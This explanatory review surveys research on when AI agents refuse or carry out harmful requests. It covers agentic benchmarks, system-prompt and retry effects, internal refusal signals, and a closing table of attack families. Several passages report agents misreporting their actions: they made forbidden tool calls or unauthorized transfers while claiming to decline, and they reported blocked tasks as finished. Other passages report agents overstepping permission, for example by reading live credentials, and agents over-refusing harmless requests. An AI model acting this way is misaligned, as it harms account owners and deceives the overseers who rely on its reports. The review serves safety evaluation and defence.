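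| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should stop | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |

On high-stakes actions, the best score was 53.3%. The models were generally no more cautious on tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, than on tasks that only asked for information. Better task performance didn't bring better judgment about stopping. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved at stopping, while newer GPT-5 models got better at acting and worse at stopping.

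In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, the agent took the action and then said it had declined. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorized $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

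The benchmark ran each task once per model and predates GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how today's best agents would score. An AI system wrote the tasks, although three reviewers each judged at least 94 of 100 sampled pairs to be well designed.

### Why passwords are especially difficult

In AgentAbstain, the two versions of a task always differ in something the agent can discover, but honest and malicious requests involving passwords may not. Someone who has forgotten a password and someone breaking into an account can both ask an agent to open the reset page, find the code in a mailbox and choose a new password. The intruder can also easily copy an honest user's explanation. Even a correct one-time code doesn't prove that the account's owner is making the request, because the agent sees the same digits whether they came from the owner or from a thief who tricked the owner into revealing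 them.

Security testing has a similar problem, since breaking into a website can be a crime or a job that its owner ordered. According to *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026), agents can't reliably verify the owner's permission and often judge a request by surface features, such as the web address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused when a harmless practice page appeared under a real site's address, but never refused in tests that placed vulnerable pages inside realistic government, healthcare, power and transportation websites. In only 18 of 800 such runs across eight models did the agent examine the site and then refuse, as the researchers wanted.

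More training can't help a model distinguish two requests if everything it sees is identical. Suppose 990 account owners and ten thieves ask for a password reset in the same words and circumstances. An agent that refuses 90% of these requests will, on average, stop nine thieves and turn away 891 owners. If it refuses 10%, it will stop one thief and turn away 99 owners. Training can change the refusal rate, but the rate will be the same for owners and thieves until the agent gets some evidence of who owns the account.

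## When is the same request refused in one setting and carried out in another?

Whether an agent refuses can depend on much more than the request. Researchers have tested this by comparing what models write in chat with what they do as agents, by varying the system prompt, language and session length, and by repeating the same request.

An agent can reasonably answer the same request differently when the setting changes who has given permission or how much harm could follow. An agent that would pay a plumber on Monday should refuse on Tuesday if the customer has since withdrawn permission. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, three commercial models opened a web page for 93–99% of requests to summarize it, but for only 21–44% of requests to use the same page for something harmful. Variation is a fault when nothing relevant has changed, or when the agent becomes less careful as the possible harm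 grows.

### Refusing in chat and complying as an agent

In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks. They wrote each task in two forms, one for a chatbot and one for an agent, changing as little as possible between them. GPT-4o went along with 12% of the requests as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. Agents that used Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10%, so a large gap wasn't inevitable. All the models date from 2024, and today's rates may be very different.

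The researchers tested whether tools or long inputs explained the difference. Giving the chat models tools had little effect. Putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the request also had little effect, except with Gemini 1.5. The researchers suspect that safety training had left out agent work, which combines tools with long inputs. Some agents also apologized and then carried on. One agent trying to get into another person's account repeatedly refused to answer the security question, then looked for a different one it might be able to answer.

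Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) found a similar but smaller gap with *AgentHarm*, a benchmark of 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud. GPT-4o refused 50% of the agent tasks and 73% of similar requests that needed only a written answer. The gap for three Claude models was about seven points, or a handful of tasks on a test of this size. The paired requests were not identical, so wording may explain part of the difference.

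Results also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5 never refused AgentHarm's harmful tasks in the plain tool-calling setup described earlier, yet Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) report in *When Refusals Fail* that it refused a very high share of an easy subset. They reached GPT-5 through an outside service that may have added its own safety filters. How refusals are scored can also affect results. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates safety refusals from replies in which a model says only that it can't do the task, since the second kind may disappear once the model has the right tool.

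### Refusing and acting in the same run

An agent can also act and then say it refused, as in AgentAbstain. Cartagena and Teixeira built the GAP benchmark to count these cases (*Mind the GAP*, 2026). In February 2026 they tested six models with mock tools in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. Each field had two scenarios with legitimate requests and seven in which the user wanted something forbidden. The user asked directly in two of those seven and used published jailbreak techniques in the other five.

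The researchers combined these scenarios with three system prompts, two ways of wording the request and three levels of monitoring, and ran each combination three times. This gave 17,420 usable results, of which 13,533 came from the forbidden requests.

Fixed rules determined whether a tool call was forbidden, and a text search looked for refusals in the model's final reply. A run counted as a GAP case if it met all of these conditions:

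GAP = the reply refuses, and it contains no planted personal data, and the model attempted at least one forbidden call

A run counted as a leak instead if the model made a forbidden call and its reply contained the personal data. The table gives results for forbidden requests under a neutral system prompt. In the remaining runs, the model made a forbidden call but neither refused nor revealed the data.

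| Model | No forbidden call | Refused but acted (GAP) | Acted and revealed data (leak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 21% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 4% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 4% | 42% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 8% | 46% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 7% | 57% |

A model can have a GAP rate of zero and still be unsafe. If it obeys every harmful request, it never writes a refusal for its actions to contradict. DeepSeek had a lower GAP rate than GPT-5.2 (4% against 21%) but made forbidden calls in more runs (79% against 69%). The first column is the better measure of safety.

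GAP cases show that a refusal in a model's reply doesn't guarantee that the model made no forbidden call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 replies but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs, or 79%. Claude did so in 7% of the runs where it refused. A company that monitored only GPT-5.2's replies would have missed most of these calls. In some runs, GPT-5.2 blanked out sensitive details in its reply while sending the real ones to a tool.

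Some cases are less serious than they sound because tool calls come before the final reply. A model may have opened a file, recognized what it contained and declined to pass it on, which is better than leaking it. If the tool call made a payment, though, the money would already be gone by the time the model refused.

Cartagena and Teixeira attribute Claude's lead mainly to avoiding tools. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of the neutral runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek, and among runs with at least one call, every model avoided forbidden ones only 11–24% of the time. But making no tool calls is a correct response to a forbidden request, and this comparison excludes most of the runs in which Claude responded that way. The legitimate requests would be a better guide if the benchmark had scored whether Claude finished the work. Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 of those runs, but an agent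 that did nothing would have scored the same.

Counting only tool calls can make a model look safer than it is. Mistral-7B, a small model that Nawal and colleagues tested, opened the web page for just 8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67%, mostly drawing on its training. But across the seven open models in their study, about a third of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, a model acted on as many as 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

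A good safety score in chat may not even help a company choose between models. Researchers at the software company Intuit tested 13 open models for *ASTRA* (2025), which measures whether an agent keeps to the rules of its job under pressure. One version of IBM's Granite scored 0.86 on that test but only 0.23 for resisting general jailbreaks in chat. Across the models, the two scores had a weak negative correlation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways*. With so few models, this result is good evidence only against a strong positive link.

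In these studies, agents were less cautious than chatbots, even though an agent that can move money has more reason for caution than a chatbot that can only explain how to do it.

### What a few lines in the system prompt can change

In the GAP tests, the neutral system prompt told models to use their tools to help the user and gave no safety guidance. A second version added instructions to check that each action was authorized and to explain any refusal. A third encouraged models to use their tools early and often. The table shows how often models made no forbidden tool call.

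| Model | Neutral | Safety instructions | Encouraged to use tools | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 |

DeepSeek was the only model that did better when encouraged to use tools, apparently because it used them less. Its average fell from 3.4 calls per run to 1.8, and the share of runs with no calls rose from 7% to 35%. Cartagena and Teixeira couldn't explain why.

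Part of this sensitivity is reasonable. A company knows what its staff and customers may do, and a model should become more careful when the company tells it to. Under the neutral prompt, models had to infer that an action was off limits, so some of the improvement may come from better information. The effect of the third prompt is harder to defend, because encouraging an agent to use its tools doesn't authorize anyone to see a patient's records. Yet GPT-5.2's rate of safe runs fell by about half under that prompt.

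Other tests also found that instructions help but don't make models refuse reliably. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests, a short instruction to refuse malicious or illegal requests raised GPT-4o's refusals from 49% to 83%, but Mistral Large 2's only from 1% to 33%. Nawal and colleagues tried a safety warning, a more restrictive tool description, and both together. On average, these cut harmful tool calls by 14 percentage points. With both, models still made the call for 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

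Even with safety instructions in place, the GAP tests recorded 219 cases, about 5% of the runs, in which a model refused in writing but still made a forbidden tool call. Every model did this at least once. Almost half of the cases came from the legal scenarios, where talk of confidentiality and legal privilege seems to prompt a written refusal quite reliably without stopping the tool call. In 167 of the cases, the model made just one forbidden call, which fits poorly with the idea that it was exploring before deciding to refuse.

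A company could therefore make its agent less safe by accident. If customers complain that the agent is too passive, for example, and someone adds a line about using tools more often, the agent may also become more likely to open files it shouldn't. A model's behavior under one system prompt is weak evidence of how it will behave under another.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested whether blocking forbidden calls made models attempt fewer of them, and found no detectable effect. The largest difference for any model was 4.5 points, and the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 points. But models learned that a block existed only when it stopped a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. The test therefore had almost no chance of detecting deterrence, and its result doesn't show that models ignore a block after encountering it. In early observations, some models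 stopped after a denial, while others tried a different tool or reported finishing a task that the software had blocked.

The blocks did reduce leaks, by 6 to 31 points under the neutral prompt. But models can rely too much on such protection. In one run, Claude recognized that the user was trying to manipulate it but still tried to read four live credentials, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would block the request if the user lacked permission. The block stopped it, but without one Claude would have handed over the credentials.

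### Does the language matter?

The best evidence on language comes from *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The network gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tasks covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, including passwords and bank details.

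To pass, an agent had to refuse malicious requests and help with harmless ones without following planted instructions or exposing private data. Refusing a harmless request counted as a failure, so the pass rates measure safe and useful behavior together.

The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but only because of the larger model. The results showed no consistent pattern across languages when separated by model and type of risk.

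Small differences between languages may be due to chance, because each model did each task only once per language, and with 156 tasks chance alone can move a rate by about eight points either way. Translation also caused technical problems, such as tools failing when a name appeared in one language in the task and another in the tool. Different people graded different languages, and they didn't always agree on what counted as harmful. The tests therefore can't show whether an agent is safer in English or equally safe in every language.

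The results suggest that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots. The best safety rates for any combination of model and risk were around 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the network's earlier chat tests, although the models and tasks were different. Automated grading was also unreliable. According to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, the two models used as judges disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time and were usually more lenient. The tested models are also old by now, since the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources first published its page on the exercise in July 2025.

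If later tests find a clear difference between languages, it will be a fault, because a Telugu speaker's bank account needs the same protection as an English speaker's, and a thief can choose the language in which the AI is least likely to refuse.

### Asking again

Seah and colleagues also noticed that an agent would sometimes refuse one task and carry out a very similar one for no obvious reason. Randomness may partly explain this. A model usually picks each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely token.

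For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how consistently four small open models respond to the same harmful requests. Each model received 876 requests 20 times each, five times at each of four temperatures, and another model labeled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Across all 20 runs, 18–28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. The share was 13–24% at the highest temperature and 5–12% at zero, where tiny differences in the chips' arithmetic can still change the outcome. Some of the variation also comes from inconsistent labeling.

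Changes in label are often small, such as from a refusal to partial help. They were concentrated in borderline requests. Larsen classed 89% of copyright requests as unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed, compared with 22% of hacking requests and no self-harm requests. Requests to reset a password may be unstable because they are also borderline, but Larsen tested chat answers, not agents.

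Average scores can hide these differences. In the joint exercise, Korean testers ran one agent five times at each of 11 temperatures and found no significant difference in its pass rate. But a pass rate can stay the same while individual answers change, if about as many switch from pass to fail as from fail to pass.

A thief can exploit this by trying again. Suppose an agent wrongly accepts a certain transfer 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it accepts at least one of 20 attempts is:

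1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A refusal rate of 95% therefore gives weak protection unless something limits the number of attempts. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw a similar effect in jailbroken agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on average for completing harmful tasks, but 80% when they counted only the most harmful of five attempts. Real attempts may not be independent, so the formula is only a rough guide.

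When the request, the user and the permission are all the same, nothing justifies a different answer. Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent, but Larsen's results show that they still vary at temperature zero. Testers can at least run each request several times and report how often the answer changes.

### Longer sessions

Models can give in to a user who keeps asking. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models on two harmful requests, one about medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for the same thing. The first reply was safe in 85–100% of conversations. By the sixth reply the rate had fallen to 38–61%, and by the 51st to 15–44%.

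Later in the conversations, the simulated user's messages became milder on average, but the replies kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that once a model has conceded something, its earlier answers make it more likely to concede more. However, they relied on a single automated judge, and a mild message can still serve a harmful goal. The models also had no tools.

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) found the opposite trend with agents in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*. They gave seven open models up to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking a balance or reading email, and then one of 400 harmful requests, which included financial fraud and unauthorized access. Every model was safer after the ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B behaved safely in 6% of cases when the harmful request came first and in 58% after 20 tasks. The safest model, a version of Gemma 4, rose from 83% to 92%.

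The two results are compatible because the sessions differed. In one study the user pushed towards a harmful goal throughout the conversation, while in the other the earlier tasks were unrelated to it. Sun and colleagues found that the earlier requests mattered most, since most models were still safer than at the start when the agent's replies were replaced with unrelated text. They recommend giving an agent a few routine tasks before it faces real users. This takes little effort and, with genuine replies, didn't make the agents less useful, but Llama still failed in 42% of cases after 20 tasks.

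Prompt length alone has no consistent effect on refusals. Hadeliya and colleagues added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to AgentHarm tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to half that or less. GPT-5's stayed high up to the longest filler they tested it with. These changes didn't always reflect a change in caution, since GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also got much worse at harmless tasks, and Grok 4 Fast could no longer do them at all with the longest filler. In a small share of refusals, the agent had already started the task before it stopped, which would be too late if the first step was a payment.

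In a long session, routine work may make an agent that handles money more likely to recognize fraud, but it also gives the agent more to keep track of, which was a problem for dots in OpenAI's tests. An agent should change its answer if something earlier in the session shows that the user is lying or has withdrawn permission, but it shouldn't give in just because the user has asked 50 times.

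## What changes inside a model when it is given tools?

A model that refuses a request in chat may carry it out once it has tools, even though its training is the same. The difference must arise as the model processes the prompt, so researchers can look for it in the numbers the model computes. Two 2026 studies did this with open models, which anyone can download and inspect. One found that an internal signal linked to refusal usually weakens when tools are present. The other found that the signal for harm remains but has to be stronger before the model refuses.

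### Reading a refusal signal

A language model processes text in a series of layers, such as the 40 in Qwen3-14B, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. Researchers often read the list for the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole request and its next token may begin an answer, a refusal or a tool call.

To find a refusal direction, researchers give a model many harmful and harmless requests and record these lists. They average the lists for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a pattern that tends to be stronger when the model is about to refuse. They can then measure how strongly any new request matches it:

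refusal reading = x · r

Here x is the list for the new request and r is the pattern, scaled to a length of 1. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Suppose a model used lists of only three numbers, and r was (0.6, 0.8, 0). A request with the list (5, 5, 2) would have a reading of 7, and a request with (1, 2, 9) would have a reading of 2.2. The model would be more likely to refuse the first request. Each model has its own scale, so readings from different models can't be compared.

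*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a pattern of internal activity that tracked refusals in each of 13 open chat models. Changing the pattern's strength also changed whether the models refused. This second test was needed because a pattern can track refusals without causing them.

### The default to call a tool

A model is given tools through text in its prompt that describes each tool and shows the format for calling it. This text affects the model even when the request is harmless. Gong, Han and colleagues studied the effect in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), using pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss". They kept pairs in which the first verb led to a tool call and the second to a written answer.

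In Qwen3-8B, the average probability of a tool call was 85% for neutrally worded requests and 0.4% for requests to discuss or analyse something. The instructions for formatting a call had the largest effect. Without them the model almost never called a tool, and with them alone it nearly always did, regardless of the request's verb. Adding the tool descriptions made it sensitive to the verb. Gong and colleagues concluded that the set-up text creates a strong default to call a tool whenever there is a task, and that words such as "discuss" suppress it.

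These requests were harmless, but Gong and colleagues point out that refusal similarly has a strong default that a compact signal can override. If so, an agent's refusal has to overcome a tendency to act that is absent in chat.

Nawal and colleagues tested which parts of a harmful request affect whether a model calls a tool. They used an AI model to replace or remove the topic, the requested operation or the level of detail. Across seven open models, changing the operation shifted the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. Six of the models also called the tool for almost every request that kept the sensitive topic but had a protective or educational purpose. The operation therefore seems to matter more than the topic, although the rewriting sometimes changed more than the intended part.

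### How often a refusal fails to carry over

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how differently models behave in chat and with tools, using 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request had three matched versions: a chat version without tools, a normal version with tools, and one with tools and pressure from the user. The wording ranged from direct requests to role play, and the system prompt was neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use.

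Each field had five simulated tools, such as one for starting a wire transfer and another for changing a student's grade. A fixed rule for each of the 20 tools determined whether a call was forbidden. One kind of rule flagged calls where a required approval was missing or the model had filled the approval field with an instruction to skip approval. The rules also flagged 1.4–3.4% of runs with harmless requests, so false alarms account for little of the gap.

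The main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call when the model has tools:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat and unsafe with tools) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B received 384 harmful requests in matched sets. It refused 75.3% of them in chat, or about 289. With tools and normal wording, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289:

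150 ÷ 289 ≈ 51.9%

The other four models ranged from 10% to 29%. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how often each model made an unsafe call when it had not refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe with tools, all harmful requests | Unsafe with tools after a chat refusal | Unsafe with tools after no chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
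| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

A chat refusal predicted safer behavior in every model, but how strongly varied widely. Llama made unsafe calls about half as often after a chat refusal as after no refusal. Qwen made them only about a sixth less often, although the two models refused almost equally often in chat.

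Command R's figure is low mostly because it rarely used tools. It called one for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool for 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Pressure from the user raised Qwen's divergence to 66% and Mistral's to 35%, made no difference to Llama's or Command R's, and slightly lowered Gemma's. Most of the divergence therefore existed without any pressure. Safety instructions reduced divergence in every model, from 25% to 3% in Gemma but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

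From these figures, Gupta and colleagues can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the prompts' wording, because the prompts in the tool versions named specific tools to use, while the chat versions didn't mention any.

### The signal predicts unsafe calls but doesn't control them well

Gupta and colleagues then took refusal readings in all five models. The average reading was lower with tools than in chat in every model except Llama, where it barely changed. In all five, lower readings were associated with unsafe calls (AUC 0.76 to 0.86).

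The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call has a lower refusal reading than a randomly chosen run without one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1, so Qwen's AUC of 0.81 means the reading orders such a pair correctly about four times out of five. Llama had the highest AUC, 0.86, even though tools hardly changed its average reading. The reading can therefore help identify risky runs in a model without explaining why tools make that model less safe.

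The researchers tested whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls by resetting it to its level in the matching chat prompt. In four models, 66–87% of the unsafe calls remained, which suggests that the weaker signal was not the only cause.

| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Model made a safe call instead | Model made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
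| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |

Most of the prevented calls disappeared because the model stopped using tools. When a model still made a call, the call was unsafe 80–96% of the time. Gemma's 90% is less impressive because only 13% of its runs were unsafe to begin with, and it almost never replaced an unsafe call with a safe one.

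Raising the signal further had a similar drawback. In Mistral and Llama, the level that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87–90% of tool calls for harmless requests. A smaller increase worked better in Mistral, cutting unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without reducing harmless tool use. No setting in any model removed nearly all unsafe calls while leaving the agent useful. A payment agent set to block nearly all fraudulent payments would also refuse legitimate ones.

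Only Command R's refusal direction passed a standard check that changing it doesn't disturb the model's replies to ordinary requests. In Qwen and Gemma, changing the direction also didn't affect chat refusals as expected. The researchers may not have captured the whole refusal mechanism, which could partly explain why they failed to restore safe behavior.

### Refusals fall when tools come into view

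Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated some of the changes that Gupta and colleagues had combined. They gave eight open models the harmful requests from AgentHarm and moved from chat to action in three steps. First, they added a system prompt that described the model as an autonomous assistant, but gave it no tools. They then made tools visible but told the model to answer in ordinary prose. Finally, they told it to carry out the request with the tools.

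The system prompt alone had little consistent effect. Making the tools visible lowered the refusal rate in all eight models, and telling the model to act lowered it further. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused. In the third column, the system prompt also encouraged the model to use its tools.

| Model | Chat | Tools visible | Tools visible and encouraged | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
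| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 55% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 81% | 73% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 79% | 74% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 72% | 64% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 86% | 79% | 67% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73% | 64% | 54% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 89% | 83% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 87% | 85% | 78% |

The total drop ranged from 15.5 points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. In seven of the eight models, more than half of the drop had already occurred when the tools were visible and the system prompt encouraged their use. Without that encouragement, visible tools accounted for 23–62% of the drop, and for more than half in only two models. Both the sight of the tools and the instructions that usually come with them therefore contribute to the drop. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that adding tools increases policy violations when the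 prompts stay the same.

Two features of the test may exaggerate the gap. First, Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model to detect refusals in chat, but with tools they checked whether the model called the function the request needed. Second, the AgentHarm requests ask for actions, which a chatbot can't perform. In chat, the models declined 30–82% of harmless requests, often giving a lack of tools as at least part of the reason. When they refused harmful requests, they seldom gave this as the only reason (5% of requests or fewer), but the two Llama models usually gave no reason, so some of their refusals may have had nothing to do with safety.

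### The harm still registers

Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether models lose their internal signal of harm when they are given tools. They calculated a "harm direction" by comparing a model's activity on harmful and harmless requests in chat. This direction still separated harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, with an AUC of 0.76–0.91, so the models still had most of the information they needed to recognize harm.

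The researchers next compared refusals in chat and with tools at the same harm reading. They defined a model's refusal threshold as the reading at which it refuses half of requests. This threshold was higher with tools than in chat for all eight models. For five of them, the chat threshold was so low that every harmful request in the test had a reading above it.

The difference was largest for the third of requests with the weakest harm signal, where the refusal rate was 43 to 98 points lower with tools than in chat. The difference was generally much smaller for the requests with the strongest signal. An agent with a high threshold for refusal may refuse an obvious crime but carry out something milder or less clear, which could easily include an unauthorized payment that looks like an ordinary one.

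The threshold in chat may look lower than it really is, because some models decline only for lack of tools. They do so whatever the harm reading, which adds refusals at low readings. The threshold also summarizes the models' behavior and doesn't identify a part of the network that determines how much harm triggers a refusal.

The internal patterns also differed between the two settings. The harm directions for chat and tools had a cosine similarity of 0.22–0.71, where 1 means they match and 0 means they are unrelated, although repeated estimates within one setting almost always agreed closely. In the seven models with a conventional design, different groups of neurons (the network's individual computing units) contributed to the harm signal in each setting. Refusals were also generally easier to disrupt in the tool setting, even for requests that a model had refused in both.

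### Do the two explanations conflict?

When a model has tools, Gupta and colleagues emphasize a weaker refusal signal, while Rodríguez and colleagues emphasize a higher threshold for harm. Both groups took similar measurements, comparing harmful with harmless requests at the point just before the reply. Gupta and colleagues called the result a refusal direction, and Rodríguez and colleagues called it a harm direction. Both found that the reading usually falls when tools are present.

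Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether this fall was specific to harm by comparing it with the change along 400 random directions in each model. The change along the harm direction was fairly typical in size. Tools change much of a model's internal activity, so the weaker signal that Gupta and colleagues measured could be a side effect of that broad change.

A higher threshold would also explain why restoring the signal did so little. Suppose a request has a reading of 5 in chat, where the threshold is 3, so the model refuses. With tools, the reading falls to 4 and the threshold rises to 6, so the model acts. Resetting the reading to 5 won't bring back the refusal, because the threshold is now 6. The reading would have to rise above its level in chat, and the steering results suggest that raising it that far would also stop many harmless tool calls.

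The threshold explanation therefore fits more of the evidence, but nobody has tested both explanations on the same models and prompts. The cause may also differ between models. When Nawal and colleagues changed a refusal signal they had measured in chat, tool calls fell by 71 points in one model and rose by 12 in another.

### Refusal is more than one signal

Researchers have also questioned whether a single direction can represent refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that strengthening a model's harm signal could make it treat a harmless instruction as harmful. Strengthening the refusal signal tended to make the model refuse without changing its internal judgment of harm. A model can therefore have a strong harm signal and still not refuse.

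How separate the harm and refusal signals look depends on where researchers measure them. Rodríguez and colleagues measured both just before the reply and found them closely aligned. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured the harm signal earlier, at the user's instruction, and found a similarity of only 0.16 with the later refusal signal in GPT-OSS. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the two signals diverge most in the late layers.

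In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three open models. The kinds included refusing to help with a crime, declining to give professional advice, and saying that a request was incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In the model they examined most closely, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had a similarity of 0.4–0.6, so they were related but distinct.

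However, strengthening almost any of them had much the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and in many cases refused all of them. The main difference was in how the models refused, for example by citing the law or saying they didn't understand. Joad and colleagues traced this to a core set of internal features that the different kinds of refusal share, along with other features specific to each kind.

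This helps explain why a stronger refusal signal made Gupta and colleagues' agents stop using tools instead of using them safely. An agent with an incomplete payment request should ask for the missing detail, and one with a forbidden request should decline. Strengthening a shared refusal signal makes both responses more likely, but it gives the agent no information about which payments the user has authorized.

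Training might repair the link between recognizing harm and refusing. *HARC* introduces a method that ties the two signals together, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability. The method was designed against jailbreaks, so to close the gap that Rodríguez and colleagues found, the link would also have to hold when the model has tools.

### Internal signals as an early warning

A model's internal refusal signal can be useful for monitoring an agent even if it gives poor control over it. The operator could check the signal before a payment goes through and ask for extra approval if it is unusually low. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity could recognize kinds of tool-calling errors that were missing from their training data. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) applies the same idea to multi-step agents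 and tries to predict a harmful action one step ahead.

False alarms could be a serious problem, because most payments are authorized. A signal with an AUC of about 0.8 might catch 70% of unauthorized payments while flagging 25% of authorized ones. If 100 of 10,000 payments were unauthorized, it would catch 70 of them and flag 2,475 authorized payments, so about 97% of the alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if an alarm triggered a quick automatic check, but users would soon tire of approving so many payments themselves.

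### How far the results reach

The main experiments measured a single decision, but real agents often make many, so Rodríguez and colleagues also ran the full AgentHarm tasks over several turns. Refusal rates differed from the single-step results by about six percentage points on average, in no consistent direction. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 8% of requests in the single-step test and 32% over several turns. For most of these models, the single-step test was a reasonable guide to behavior in longer tasks. The multi-turn test didn't cover agents that remember earlier jobs or work for days.

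The gap also appeared when the forbidden action was harmful only because of who would receive the information. Rodríguez and colleagues created 250 scenarios in which the system prompt prohibited sharing private details with unauthorized people. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of the forbidden requests in chat but only 0.4% when told to use an ordinary email tool, although the system prompt stated the rule in both settings. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 86% to zero. The rates for the two Gemma models fell by only 8 and 11 percentage points, and the change for gpt-oss-20b was small enough to be due to chance.

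Both groups mostly tested the models with reasoning turned off. The gap might persist with reasoning on, since Ri and colleagues found that reasoning seldom changes whether a model refuses, but they tested chat requests without tools.

Both groups took their internal measurements from open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't take the same measurements from commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra because they lack access to the weights. Companies can take them from their own models, and they could also check when the gap first appears in training, which Rodríguez and colleagues couldn't determine from finished models.

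## What kinds of attack get past a refusal?

Some attacks hide the purpose of a request, some press a model repeatedly or search for its weak spots, and some leave the request looking ordinary but change who the instruction comes from. These need different defenses, so a company can't tell from an agent's overall attack success rate which safeguard to improve. The table groups attacks into seven families by the mistaken assumption each exploits.

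| Family | Assumption it exploits | Usual attacker | Defense that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False authority or identity | People have the identity and permission they claim | User | Checking both outside the conversation |
| Fictional or role framing | Requests inside a story or game have no real effects | User | Judging a tool call by its effects |
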